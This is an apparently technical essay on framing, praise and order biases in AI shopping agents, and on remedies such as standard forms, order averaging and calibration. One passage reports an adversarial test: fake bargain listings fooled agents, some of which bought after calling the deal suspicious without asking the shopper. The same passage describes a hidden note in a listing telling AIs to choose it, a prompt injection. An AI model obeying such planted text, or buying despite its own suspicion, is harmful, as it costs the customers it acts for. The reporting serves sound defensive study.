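Seven models answered each prompt with "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues then compared the answers to the gain and loss wordings in 6,644 cases. The recommendation changed in 2,153 of them, or 32.4%. Only 42 changes were between "yes" and "no". The rest were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording (1,301 cases) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases). The loss wording made the models more reluctant but rarely reversed a recommendation. Such changes could still determine whether a shopping agent makes a purchase.

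The effect appeared in every model, from 21.6% of cases for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases, more often than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. The wording affected risk ratings most when success was unlikely. The loss wording raised them by an average of 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, compared with 0.11 points at 80%.

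Zhang and colleagues tested both remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios they had set aside and reworded to sound like ordinary conversation. Each model answered every version three times.

| Treatment | Recommendation changes between gain and loss wording |
|---|---|
| None | 34.20% |
| Instruction to look past the wording | 22.83% |
| Both probabilities stated in one standard sentence | 6.68% |

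The instruction was to work out both probabilities before giving advice and to base the advice on them, however the prompt stated them. This removed about a third of the changes. The standard sentence always gave the chance of a positive outcome first, then the chance of no positive outcome. It reduced the changes to about the noise floor, which was 7.12% for repeated answers to the same conversational prompt.

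That last result follows almost automatically from the design. The gain and loss versions of a scenario differ in a single sentence, and the rewriting replaces both sentences with the same one. The models therefore received identical prompts, so the exact guarantee applies, and the 6.68% is how often they answered the same prompt differently. But Zhang and colleagues filled in the probabilities from their own templates, so the experiment didn't test the difficult part, extracting them from text that somebody else wrote.

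The models still changed their advice in more than a fifth of cases even though the instruction described the right procedure, which is perhaps the more useful finding.

The method in *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) involves more steps than giving the model an instruction. The model first answers the question as it stands. It then rephrases the question with the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. This takes four calls per question. Lim and colleagues tested the method on eight fairly small models with questions about social stereotypes, such as which of two people is bad at something. The text gave no evidence either way, so the correct answer was always "unknown". On average, DeFrame reduced the difference in bias between positively and negatively phrased questions by 92% and the overall bias by 93%.

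Those percentages measure something different from the reduction that Zhang and colleagues achieved, although they look better. They compare average bias under the two framings, so a model could change many individual answers and still score zero if the changes cancelled out. A method that makes a model say "unknown" more often will also do well on questions where that is always correct, but a shopping agent usually has to pick something. DeFrame gives no guarantee either, since the model starts from different first answers under the two framings. But it needs no list of fields, so it might be worth trying on descriptions that don't fit into a form.

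### Removing praise from the listing

Wang's study of software tools shows how a standard form affects sales language. AI agents often find tools, such as a program that sends emails, in public registries where the providers write their own descriptions. Wang gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a task and two listings, and recorded which tool they called. The test listing could contain a superlative, a claim of popularity, an endorsement by unnamed experts, a promise of happy users, or all four. None of these phrases included a number or a capability.

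All four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the model picked the tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it no more than one superlative did. Praise might carry a little information, but any provider can add it with almost no effort, so an agent that gives it this much weight is making a mistake.

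Praise also led the models to pick tools that could not do the job. In one task, the agent had to email 120 people, and the praised tool could reach only 3 recipients while its rival could reach 500. Across four tasks with such numerical limits, praise raised the rate at which nano picked the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. Praise never had this effect when the tool lacked a required region or language, so the models seem to have handled plain mismatches well but numerical limits badly.

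Wang then showed the same facts as structured fields. The table gives nano's share of correct picks on the tasks with numerical limits.

| Format | Weaker tool praised | No praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 49% | 84% |
| Structured fields | 75% | 88% |

Replacing prose that contained praise with fields that had none raised nano's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. Nano already chose correctly in 84% of trials when the prose had no praise, so the fields added little. For mini, removing the praise added 13 points, while changing the format had no clear effect. A registry or agent that can make only one of these changes should remove the praise. Warning the agent is a poor substitute, since in a separate set of trials, a notice that some tools came from commercial partners had a clear effect on only one of five models.

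The model may also have to calculate with the values in the fields, and it can make mistakes. One task needed a tool that could handle a 300 MB file, and the tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in half of the trials even without praise, and with clean fields it still chose correctly only 70% of the time. The mixed units may have caused the errors, although Wang's six tasks of this kind are too few to establish that. A program can check a hard requirement like this one by converting the limits to megabytes, comparing each with 300 MB and removing every tool that falls short before the model sees the list.

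### Missing and false facts

A standard form can lose details that the customer would care about. For example, one pair of headphones might run for 30 hours with noise cancellation on, while another lasts that long only with it off. If the form lists "30 hours" for both, the agent will consistently ignore the difference. The builder could add a field for this condition, but listings will always contain other conditions that nobody anticipated. A second program can look for conditions that don't fit the form and refer those offers to the customer.

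Other descriptions have more than one reasonable reading. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, a mathematical paper from 2024, allows several standard forms for an input that has no single one. An agent could handle "up to 30 hours" similarly, choosing once with the field set to 30 hours and once with a lower figure, and asking the customer only if the purchase changed.

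False facts are a worse problem, because a standard form makes them look as credible as true ones. In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks asked nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to buy Christmas presents from invented shops. The listings used Shopify's format for AI shopping agents. Search Engine Journal reports that one of the ten listings for each present was an implausibly good deal. For the candle, that listing had a price of $6 and a perfect rating from 39,000 reviews, while the others cost between $24 and $40.

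The models bought the fake in 1,202 of 3,240 trips, or 37%. Claude Opus never did, but Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. The models could ask the shopper questions, but none asked about a deal it had called suspicious. They bought the fake 53% of the time when the shopper requested the best value, compared with 19% when the shopper gave no preference.

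Removing sales language would have done little here, since the lie was in the price and rating fields. Another listing on each shelf carried a hidden note telling AIs to choose it, and this worked only 14 times in all 6,156 trips, including those without the fake. False numbers in ordinary fields were far more effective than a blatant attempt to give the agent orders. (No money changed hands, and the models ran without whatever extra checks the companies' own apps may have, so 37% is not an estimate of how often real customers lose money.)

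False claims can also be plausible. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that a single factual claim from a merchant led agents to switch to a more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. The cart still matched the listing, so comparing the two will not catch the switch.

The defence has to come from outside the seller's text. The form can record who supplied each value, so that the agent can give a platform's count of completed sales more weight than a seller's own claim. A program can also compare the numbers and stop the purchase when, say, the price is less than half the median for similar products. This check would also stop purchases in genuine clearance sales, but asking the customer about them takes little time, and the models in Manić's test didn't ask.

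### Small changes that reorder the list

Even with a correct form, a trivial change in an offer can change the agent's choice. Suppose the program sorts by price, and offer X costs $99.99 with 4.3 stars while offer Y costs $100.00 with 4.4 stars, so X is listed first. If X's price rises by two cents, which no customer would care about, Y moves into first place, and an agent that favours the first slot may switch from X to Y. Rounding also magnifies small differences. If the form rounds ratings to the nearest half star, 4.24 becomes 4.0 and 4.26 becomes 4.5.

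Dym and colleagues proved that no sorting rule can avoid such jumps when there are at least two items with at least two numerical attributes each. Suppose a rule lists offer X above offer Y, and the two offers change gradually until each has the price and rating that the other had at the start. With two attributes, this can happen without the offers ever being identical. If the list never jumps, X has to stay first throughout. But the final pair of offers is the same as the original pair, so the rule must produce the same list as before, which now has Y at the top. The list must therefore have jumped at some point. With prices alone the argument fails, because the two prices have to be equal at some point, and the offers can change places there without a jump.

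An agent that picks one offer has to switch at some point as the offers change, and a switch between two nearly equal offers does the customer little harm. Switches matter more when the model strongly favors certain slots, because reordering can then switch its choice between offers that are far from equal. These switches also give a seller a reason to undercut a rival by one cent.

To measure how the jumps affect accuracy, Dym and colleagues trained a simple neural network to recognise handwritten digits, each represented by 100 points in random order. Most of the improvement came from a crude standard form, sorting the points along one axis, which raised the share of digits identified correctly from 25.5% to 85.6%. The best result, 88.7%, came from averaging over 25 sorted orders, which the researchers drew so that the chance of each order changed gradually as the points moved.

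An average that weights its orders equally can also avoid the jumps, but Dym and colleagues proved that it must include every possible order, and ten offers have 3,628,800.

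## Averaging choices over option orders

A standard form determines which offer appears in the position the agent favours, but it doesn't remove the agent's bias toward that position. *Order averaging* puts every offer in that position in turn. A program asks the model to make the same choice several times, with the offers in a different order each time, and combines the answers.

### The method and its guarantee

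1. Choose a set G of orders.
2. For each order g in G, start a fresh conversation and show the model the offers in that order.
3. Translate the answer from slots back into offers. If the model gives the third slot a probability of 60%, that figure belongs to whichever offer stood third.
4. Average each offer's figures over all the orders and pick the offer with the highest average.

Write L for the list as it arrives, gL for the list after rearrangement by g, and p(a; gL) for the probability that the model gives offer a when it sees gL. The average is

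Q(a; L) = (1/|G|) Σ p(a; gL),

where the sum runs over the orders in G and |G| is their number.

If G contains every possible order, Q does not depend on how the list arrived. Suppose the platform had supplied the offers in another order, hL. The program then averages p(a; ghL) over all g. Exactly one g turns hL into any given list, so the model sees the same lists as before, once each. The sum has the same terms in a different sequence, and therefore

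Q(a; hL) = Q(a; L) for every offer a and every rearrangement h.

This holds for any model, however biased, as does the guarantee for a standard form. It covers only the order of the options, because new wording changes p itself. Ties also need a rule that doesn't depend on the order in which options arrive, such as the secret key that breaks ties in a standard form.

By the same proof, an agent that shuffles the offers at random and asks its model once also picks offer a with probability Q(a; L), so it satisfies framing invariance with a single call. But if the model always picks the first offer, the agent buys at random. Shuffling turns slot bias into noise, which raises the noise floor to the flip rate. The extra calls in order averaging are worth making only because they can recover a preference that the bias was hiding.

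### Cheaper sets of orders

Eight offers can be arranged in 40,320 orders. At a little over two cents per query, trying them all would cost about $900 per purchase, so in practice G has to be much smaller.

| Orders shown | Calls for eight offers | What cancels | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40,320 | Every effect of order | Nothing |
| Cyclic shifts | 8 | Any fixed bonus for a slot | Effects of neighbours and relative order |
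| One order and its reverse | 2 | A bonus that rises or falls steadily down the list | A preference for the ends over the middle, or the opposite |
| m random orders | m | Every effect, on average over many draws | Chance differences, which shrink as m grows |

Cyclic shifts move the first offer to the end again and again: ABCDEFGH, BCDEFGHA, CDEFGHAB and so on. Over the eight orders, each offer stands once in each slot. Suppose the model's score for an offer is v(a), which depends on its content, plus a bonus b(j) for standing in slot j. With K offers, the scores of offer a add up to

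K·v(a) + b(1) + b(2) + … + b(K).

The bonuses add the same amount to every offer, so they can't affect the ranking. They can be any size and can vary between purchases, as long as a slot's bonus doesn't depend on which offer is in it.

Averaging over just one order and its reverse takes fewer runs but cancels less of the position bias. With four slots, reversal exchanges the first with the fourth and the second with the third. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that a bonus of 3, 1, −1 and −3 down the list therefore cancels completely. A bonus for the first slot alone does not, because each offer at either end of the list gets it once and the offers in the middle never do. In the paper's tests of open models on questions with four options, about half of a typical letter preference remained after averaging over the two orders.

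Averaging over random orders doesn't guarantee that any single purchase is unaffected by order, but using more orders steadily reduces the effect. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, using a decision model, which returns a probability for every option in one step instead of writing text. They measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right under every order they tried. Over seven sets of questions, the gap was 10.4 percentage points with one order per answer, 7.0 when the model averaged over two random orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight.

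In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on four-option questions about recordings, comparing a majority vote over the four cyclic shifts of the options with one over all 24 possible orders. The cyclic shifts improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and test, by an average of 2.7 points. Using all 24 orders added another 1.5 points on average but required six times as many calls. If those results carry over to shopping, a builder with a short list gets most of the benefit from the cyclic shifts alone.

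### Averaging scores or counting votes

Many commercial models return only an answer, without scores or probabilities. The program then has to count votes, which discards information it may need.

Suppose an agent scores three offers on their content, giving A 1.0, B 0.8 and C 0.5, and adds 0.6 to whichever offer is listed first.

| Order shown | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
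| A, B, C | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| B, C, A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | B |
| C, A, B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | C |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | A |

The model picks whichever offer comes first, so the vote is a three-way tie. Using all six orders still gives a tie, because each offer wins twice. Averaging the scores ranks the offers correctly, with each average 0.2 above the offer's content score.

When a model returns probabilities instead of scores, the program can average their logarithms. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of an offer's probability is its score minus a number that is the same for every offer in that order, so averaging logarithms gives the same ranking as averaging scores. Averaging the probabilities themselves also gives the right ranking here (41%, 34% and 25%), but it doesn't exactly cancel a slot bonus. If an agent returns only its pick, the program can estimate the probabilities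 by asking it several times under each order.

This failure of voting also happens with real models. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, describe a school science question about which items would be most useful at home in a power failure. A small model that they had compressed to save memory chose option A under all four cyclic shifts, whatever option A was, so each of the four answers got one vote. Averaging its probabilities gave 38% to the right answer, flashlights and extra batteries, and 24% to the runner-up. (They selected this question to illustrate the effect.)

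Over their whole test, the method of combining answers mattered much less. For the compressed model, averaging log-probabilities was 0.5 points more accurate than voting, well within the margin of error. Averaging left fewer answers dependent on order, with a flip rate of 27.1% compared with 32.7% for voting. But the test used the average probabilities to break tied votes, which an agent that sees only answers can't do, so the comparison probably makes voting look better than it would be for such an agent.

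### Effects of neighbouring offers

Averaging over cyclic shifts can fail to remove a bias that depends on which offers are next to each other, because the shifts barely change the sequence. Among the shifts of ABC, for example, B comes directly after A in all but BCA, where A is last.

Suppose C is a poor offer, so the option directly after it looks better by comparison and gains 0.6 to its score. The content scores are the same as before, and there is no slot bonus.

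| Orders shown | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| ACB, CBA, BAC | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | B |
| All six | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |

Suppose an agent favors whichever of A and B comes right after C, and is otherwise indifferent between them. In the cyclic shifts of ABC (ABC, BCA and CAB), A comes right after C twice and B never does. In the cyclic shifts of ACB (ACB, CBA and BAC), B comes right after C twice and A never does. If the agent averages its choices over the cyclic shifts of the list it receives, it will buy A when the list arrives as ABC and B when it arrives as ACB, even though each offer appears once in every position.

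The K! orders of K offers fall into (K − 1)! separate cycles, and cyclic averaging covers only one of them. With eight offers there are 5,040 cycles. The program can stop the platform from choosing the cycle by sorting the offers before rotating them. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, tested this idea on decision problems. Shuffling the options once changed the answer of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37.8% of questions, averaged over five tests. Averaging over the shifts of the shuffled list, with a correction for bias toward certain answer letters, reduced this to 19.5%. Starting the shifts from a fixed order instead reduced it to zero.

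The design guarantees that zero even if the neighbour effect remains. If the sorting rule happens to produce ACB, the agent buys B every time. Zhang's method tries to make the result depend less on one arbitrary cycle. It ranks the options by the averaged result, rotates the new ranking and averages again. After 20 rounds, it averages all the rounds. This made the model's confidence match its accuracy better, while accuracy stayed about the same. With 20 options, the method requires 400 readings of the list instead of 20.

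Some sets of orders deal with direct neighbours at no extra cost. For four offers, the orders

ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

put each offer once in each slot, and each offer comes directly after every other offer exactly once. If a score depends only on the content, the slot and the offer directly before, averaging over these four orders gives the same result as averaging over all 24. Sets like this exist for any even number of offers, with as many orders as offers, while an odd number may need twice as many. Effects that reach further along the list can still survive.

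Neighbour effects probably matter more on long lists. With four options, Liu and colleagues found that cyclic shifts and eight random orders both left a gap of 0.1 points between average accuracy and accuracy under every order. With 60 options, the 60 cyclic shifts left a gap of 3.9 points and eight random orders left 2.8. They suspect that rotation preserves some bias because it keeps the options in the same relative order. *Maya a1* (2026), a test of another decision model, sensibly uses all the cyclic shifts for short lists and random orders for long ones.

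Shortening the list also helps. With four options, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy under every order Liu and colleagues tried, but with 151 options it kept only 44.2%. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) has the model first score each option alone, where order can have no effect, and then compare a shortlist under cyclic shifts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this eliminated order sensitivity without lowering accuracy, but it used 14 to 32 times as much text as a single call.

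A builder who controls the model's internals has an alternative to averaging. Liu and colleagues changed a small model so that it processed each option without access to the other options or to that option's position in the list, and combined them only in the final step. This gave exact order invariance in one call, and a model trained this way was as accurate on average as an ordinary one. Customers of a commercial model can't make this change, so averaging remains the practical method for them.

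### What four orders achieved on two small models

Khan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, mainly to compare whether a fixed computing budget is better used for extra option orders or extra numerical precision. Each model answered 300 four-option questions from each of four tests, two on school science, one on general knowledge and one on choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Each model received every question with its options in eight orders: the four cyclic shifts of the original order and the four cyclic shifts of its reverse.

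Both models were biased toward one slot. The smaller model chose the last slot 40% of the time and the larger model chose the first 29% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. Across the eight orders, the smaller model changed its answer at least once on 77% of questions, and the larger model did so on 55%.

| At full precision | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
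| Accuracy with one order | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy averaged over four orders | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Flip rate with one order | 0.416 | 0.277 |
| Flip rate after averaging | 0.193 | 0.153 |

Averaging raised accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 points (the first figure differs from the table because of rounding). Most of the gain came from the second order, which added 3.5 and 3.2 points. When Khan and colleagues compressed the smaller model until it chose the first slot 78% of the time, averaging over four orders added 12.6 points, as one would expect if averaging mainly cancels slot bias. When they compressed both models until their answers were barely better than guesses, averaging did almost nothing, because it can only uncover a preference that already exists.

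The remaining flips are not random, because the program chose the option with the highest probability without sampling, so the same order should give the same answer. The flip rate after averaging measures how often the result from the four shifts of the original order differs from the result from the four shifts of its reverse. The average is the same wherever a cycle of shifts starts, so every remaining flip is a case where the two cycles give different results.

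A fixed bonus for a slot can't explain much of that disagreement, because both cycles put every option in every slot. It can explain a little because Khan and colleagues averaged probabilities, and slot bonuses cancel exactly only in scores or log-probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities gave fewer flips in all eight settings where the models still worked. The rest must come from effects that depend on the options themselves, such as one option looking better beside another, or a slot helping short answers more than long ones. Khan and colleagues mention neighbour effects as a possible cause but didn't separate them from the others. A seller's place in the sequence could therefore still affect the choice of an agent that averages over cyclic shifts.

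### Larger models

Li, Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). They placed the right answer to every question in the first slot, then in the second, third and fourth, and compared the four accuracies. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst slots on English general-knowledge questions.

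| Model | Immediate answer | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning both reduce position bias, and that models in thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, are nearly immune. The evidence for reasoning is fairly good, although they tested thinking mode on only two DeepSeek models. The effect of size is less reliable, since Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered immediately. The gap also varies by language. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic, so a builder should test an agent in the languages its customers use.

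A small accuracy gap between slots doesn't show that individual choices are stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, and the variation in its accuracy between slots fell from 5.56 points to 0.81. Yet its answer still depended on the order for 53% of questions, compared with 55% without reasoning.

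In a more direct test, Ok and colleagues gave three recent OpenAI models general-knowledge questions under the four cyclic shifts of the options, and repeated the first order to measure how often answers changed by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's answer changed in 1.6% of cases when the order changed and 1.7% when it did not. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear effect of order, at 21.0% compared with 16.8%. Sol and Terra therefore had hardly any order bias on these questions for averaging to remove.

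Unlike an exam question, a choice between similar products often has no right answer. In Wang's study of software tools, order mattered most when the listings gave the agent no basis for choosing. Given two identical listings, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each chose the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. A good result on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't need order averaging when shopping, and a builder should repeat the test with closely matched offers.

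### Stable mistakes and invented preferences

An answer that no longer changes with the order can still be wrong. If a model picks the best offer under 40% of orders and one particular worse offer under the other 60%, a vote over all the orders will always choose the worse offer.

Ok and colleagues tested averaging over an order and its reverse in 41 open models. Averaging raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions on which the models chose the same wrong option under every tested order rose by 6.2 points. Of the questions on which a model's answer stopped changing, 39% settled on a wrong option. Averaging seldom spoiled a good answer, since in nine out of ten of these cases the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice. In 38% of them, the model had been wrong under every cyclic shift and moved from one wrong option to another. The main loss is that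 averaging hides the instability, which would have given some warning of a mistake.

Averaging can also make indifference look like a preference. Suppose two pairs of headphones are equally good and their averaged scores are 1.201 and 1.200. The agent will buy the first pair every time. The customer loses nothing, but one seller gets all the sales because of a meaningless difference, and anyone looking at the purchases would infer a firm preference. The builder can have the agent treat offers as tied when their scores differ by less than a set margin, then choose between them by price or at random.

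Averaging over both orders can also understate a preference, because slot bias pulls the average towards an even split. In the data that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyses, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time over both orders, but 83% of the time where the order did not decide the answer.

An agent can address all three problems by keeping the individual answers and reporting their spread along with its choice. In the example with the slot bonus, A's average lead over B was 0.2, but its lead under the three orders was 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2. Together, these figures show that A is the best guess and that the order could have reversed the choice. When only the picks are available, their pattern still helps. If four orders produce four different offers, always in the same slot, the picks don't show which offer the model prefers. If the picks split between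 the same two offers regardless of slot, the model probably rates those two similarly, and the agent can take the cheaper one or ask the customer.

Low agreement between orders is a useful but imprecise sign that an averaged answer may be wrong. When Khan and colleagues compared a correct averaged answer with a wrong one, the correct answer had higher agreement about 70% of the time for the smaller model and 80% for the larger, counting ties as half. The probability a model assigned to its answer under a single order was almost as informative, at 69% and 78%. Agreement is therefore most useful for models whose probabilities aren't available.

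The spread also covers only the orders the program tried. Ok and colleagues tested eight models on all 24 orders of four-option questions. The answer changed on 38% of questions under the cyclic shifts and on 47% under all 24 orders. For about one in ten questions that looked stable under the cyclic shifts, the answer changed under another, equally balanced set of four orders. Changing the set of orders from time to time during testing will reveal some of these cases. For the live agent, the builder may prefer a fixed set, which gives the same answer each time but also keeps the same errors.

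## Measuring an order bias once and correcting for it

Averaging over four orders takes four model calls per purchase. If an agent favours the first slot by the same amount each time, its builder can instead measure that preference on test queries and remove it from every later answer, so that each purchase needs only one call. This method, called *calibration*, depends on the bias staying the same from one purchase to the next, which is doubtful for shopping agents.

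### Measuring the bias on an empty input

The idea comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that learned a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Reordering the examples alone could move a small version's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

"Calibrate Before Use" measures the bias by putting "N/A" in place of the review to be classified. An unbiased model would give "positive" a probability of 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave it 61.8%, leaving 38.2% for "negative". Dividing the probabilities for later reviews by these figures corrects the bias. For example, if GPT-3 rates a real review 60% positive and 40% negative, the divisions give 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05. These rescale to 48% and 52%, so the answer changes to "negative". With no examples in the prompt,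 the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting texts into 14 topics from 22.0% to 59.7%, one of the largest gains.

Zhao and colleagues point out that this correction applies to only one prompt, because changing the examples or format would give "N/A" a different score. An empty input also isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether one text supports another. When both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards "yes". A builder who tests an agent with two blank listings could make a similar mistake, because the sensible response may be to buy neither.

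*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) also measures slot bias with empty prompts, but uses the result to put the right answer more often in slots the model picks less often. That makes an exam fairer. A shopping agent can't do this, because the right offer isn't known in advance.

### Estimating a slot bias and dividing it out

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured the bias on real questions instead of empty ones. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives to slot i is

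p(i) = s(i) · c(offer in slot i) / Z.

Here s is the *slot prior*, the probabilities the model would give the slots if all the offers were equally attractive. The factor c is the model's preference based on content, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The slot prior is another form of the fixed slot bonus from order averaging, since adding a bonus to a score multiplies the probability.

1. Take a small sample of questions and ask each one under all the cyclic shifts of its options.
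2. For each slot, average the logarithm of its probability over the shifts. Every offer stands in every slot once, so content adds the same amount to each slot's average, and any difference between slots comes from s.
3. Turn the averages back into probabilities that add up to one, then average these over the sample.
4. Ask each later question once, divide each slot's probability by its prior, and rescale.

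In this invented sample question, the model likes A best, then B, then C.

| Order shown | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| B, C, A | 46% | 15% | 38% |
| C, A, B | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Average of the logarithms, converted back | 47% | 23% | 23% |
| Slot prior | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Now suppose the agent compares three new offers and gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Dividing each by the prior for its slot gives 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which rescale to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The agent buys the second offer instead of the first, because an average offer in the first slot would also have received 0.50.

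Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models, nearly all open models from 2023. For each answer slot, they recorded how often a model chose the right answer when that answer was in the slot, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of these rates. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, when PriDe used 5% of the questions as its sample.

| Test | Method | Cost relative to asking once | Fall in bias | Gain in accuracy |
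|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, four options | Cyclic averaging | 4 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| School science, four options | PriDe | 1.15 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Common sense, five options | Cyclic averaging | 5 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| Common sense, five options | PriDe | 1.2 | 6.9 | 1.7 |

PriDe removed almost two thirds as much bias as averaging with a fraction of the computation, but improved accuracy less than a quarter as much. Averaging combines several readings of the same question and cancels slot effects specific to that question, which a general correction misses. PriDe's correction can overshoot when a model has little bias to begin with. On general-knowledge questions, it raised the bias measure for the largest Llama 2 model from 4.1 to 5.7.

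In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran PriDe on three newer open models and seven tests. PriDe made answers more consistent across orders in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and test. But when Llama-3.1-8B judged pairs of difficult answers, PriDe reduced the share of pairs on which the model made the same choice in both orders from 34.8% to 16.2%.

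### When the bias depends on the offers

PriDe uses the same slot prior for every question, which is a fair approximation on exams. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues got similar estimates of the prior from 2% and 20% of the questions. An estimate from one subject also worked reasonably well on others, with a small loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

Wang's study of software tools is a harder test because it measured the order effect in the same model with different kinds of listings. The table shows GPT-5.4-nano's first-slot advantage, which is how much more often the model picked a tool when it was listed first than when it was listed second.

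| The two listings | First-slot advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Identical | +72 |
| Equivalent, without praise | +47 |
| One tool lacks the required region or language | 0 |
| One tool has too low a numeric limit but carries praise, in prose | −71 |
| One tool has too low a numeric limit, in structured fields without praise | −20 |

A constant bias is compatible with the zero but not with the −71. If one tool can't do the job, it loses from either slot, so a bonus for coming first makes no visible difference. But a constant bonus for the first slot can't give the second slot an advantage. By these figures, nano picked the praised but inadequate tool in roughly one trial in six when it came first and six in seven when it came second.

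A comparison between equally capable tools supports the same conclusion. Adding praise multiplied the odds that nano chose a tool by about 5 when the tool was listed first and by about 130 when it was listed second. Under PriDe's formula, the two factors would be equal.

Suppose a builder had measured nano's order bias on identical listings, which seems the cleanest way to do it. Nano's first-slot advantage there is 72 points, meaning it picks the first listing 86% of the time, so the slot prior is 0.86 for the first slot and 0.14 for the second. In the trials with praise and a numeric limit, nano already chose the second slot about 86% of the time. Treating the slots' shares as probabilities, dividing each by its prior and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the second slot's share to 97%. The correction makes the agent more biased because it favors the second slot, which nano already favored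 in these trials.

Wang broke the order effect down by condition only after seeing the data, and the breakdown covers two small models. The exact figures may not hold up elsewhere, but a swing of 143 points is hard to put down to chance. (The other model, GPT-5.4-mini, moved from +72 with identical listings to −14 with praise beside a numeric limit, a weaker version of the same reversal.)

Different models also need different corrections. With two neutral listings, the first-slot advantage was +100 points for GPT-4o, +73 for OpenAI's o4-mini and +60 for DeepSeek-V3, but −59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the 27 runs that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyses, models chose the first-listed text between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the run.

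A builder can check for this problem by estimating the prior separately on several kinds of purchase, including near-ties, clear winners and listings with sales language. One correction is enough if the estimates agree, but if they have different signs, the builder should average over orders instead. Rewriting the offers into a standard form first should make purchases more alike, though for nano it reduced the reversal without eliminating it.

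### Missing probabilities, long lists and model updates

PriDe needs the probability of every slot for each live purchase, but many hosted models return only text, which leaves the program no probabilities to divide by the measured bias. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GYROval* that reordering the options is the only workable remedy in that case. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers to each question and counting them. At a little over two cents a query, that would cost more than $2 per purchase, compared with about nine cents for averaging over four orders.

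Reasoning causes a similar problem even when probabilities are available. A model that writes out its reasoning has usually settled on an answer by the time it names a slot, so the probability of that slot is close to 100%. Dividing by the prior then changes almost nothing, even though order may have influenced the reasoning. To detect the bias, the program would have to sample the full reasoning many times.

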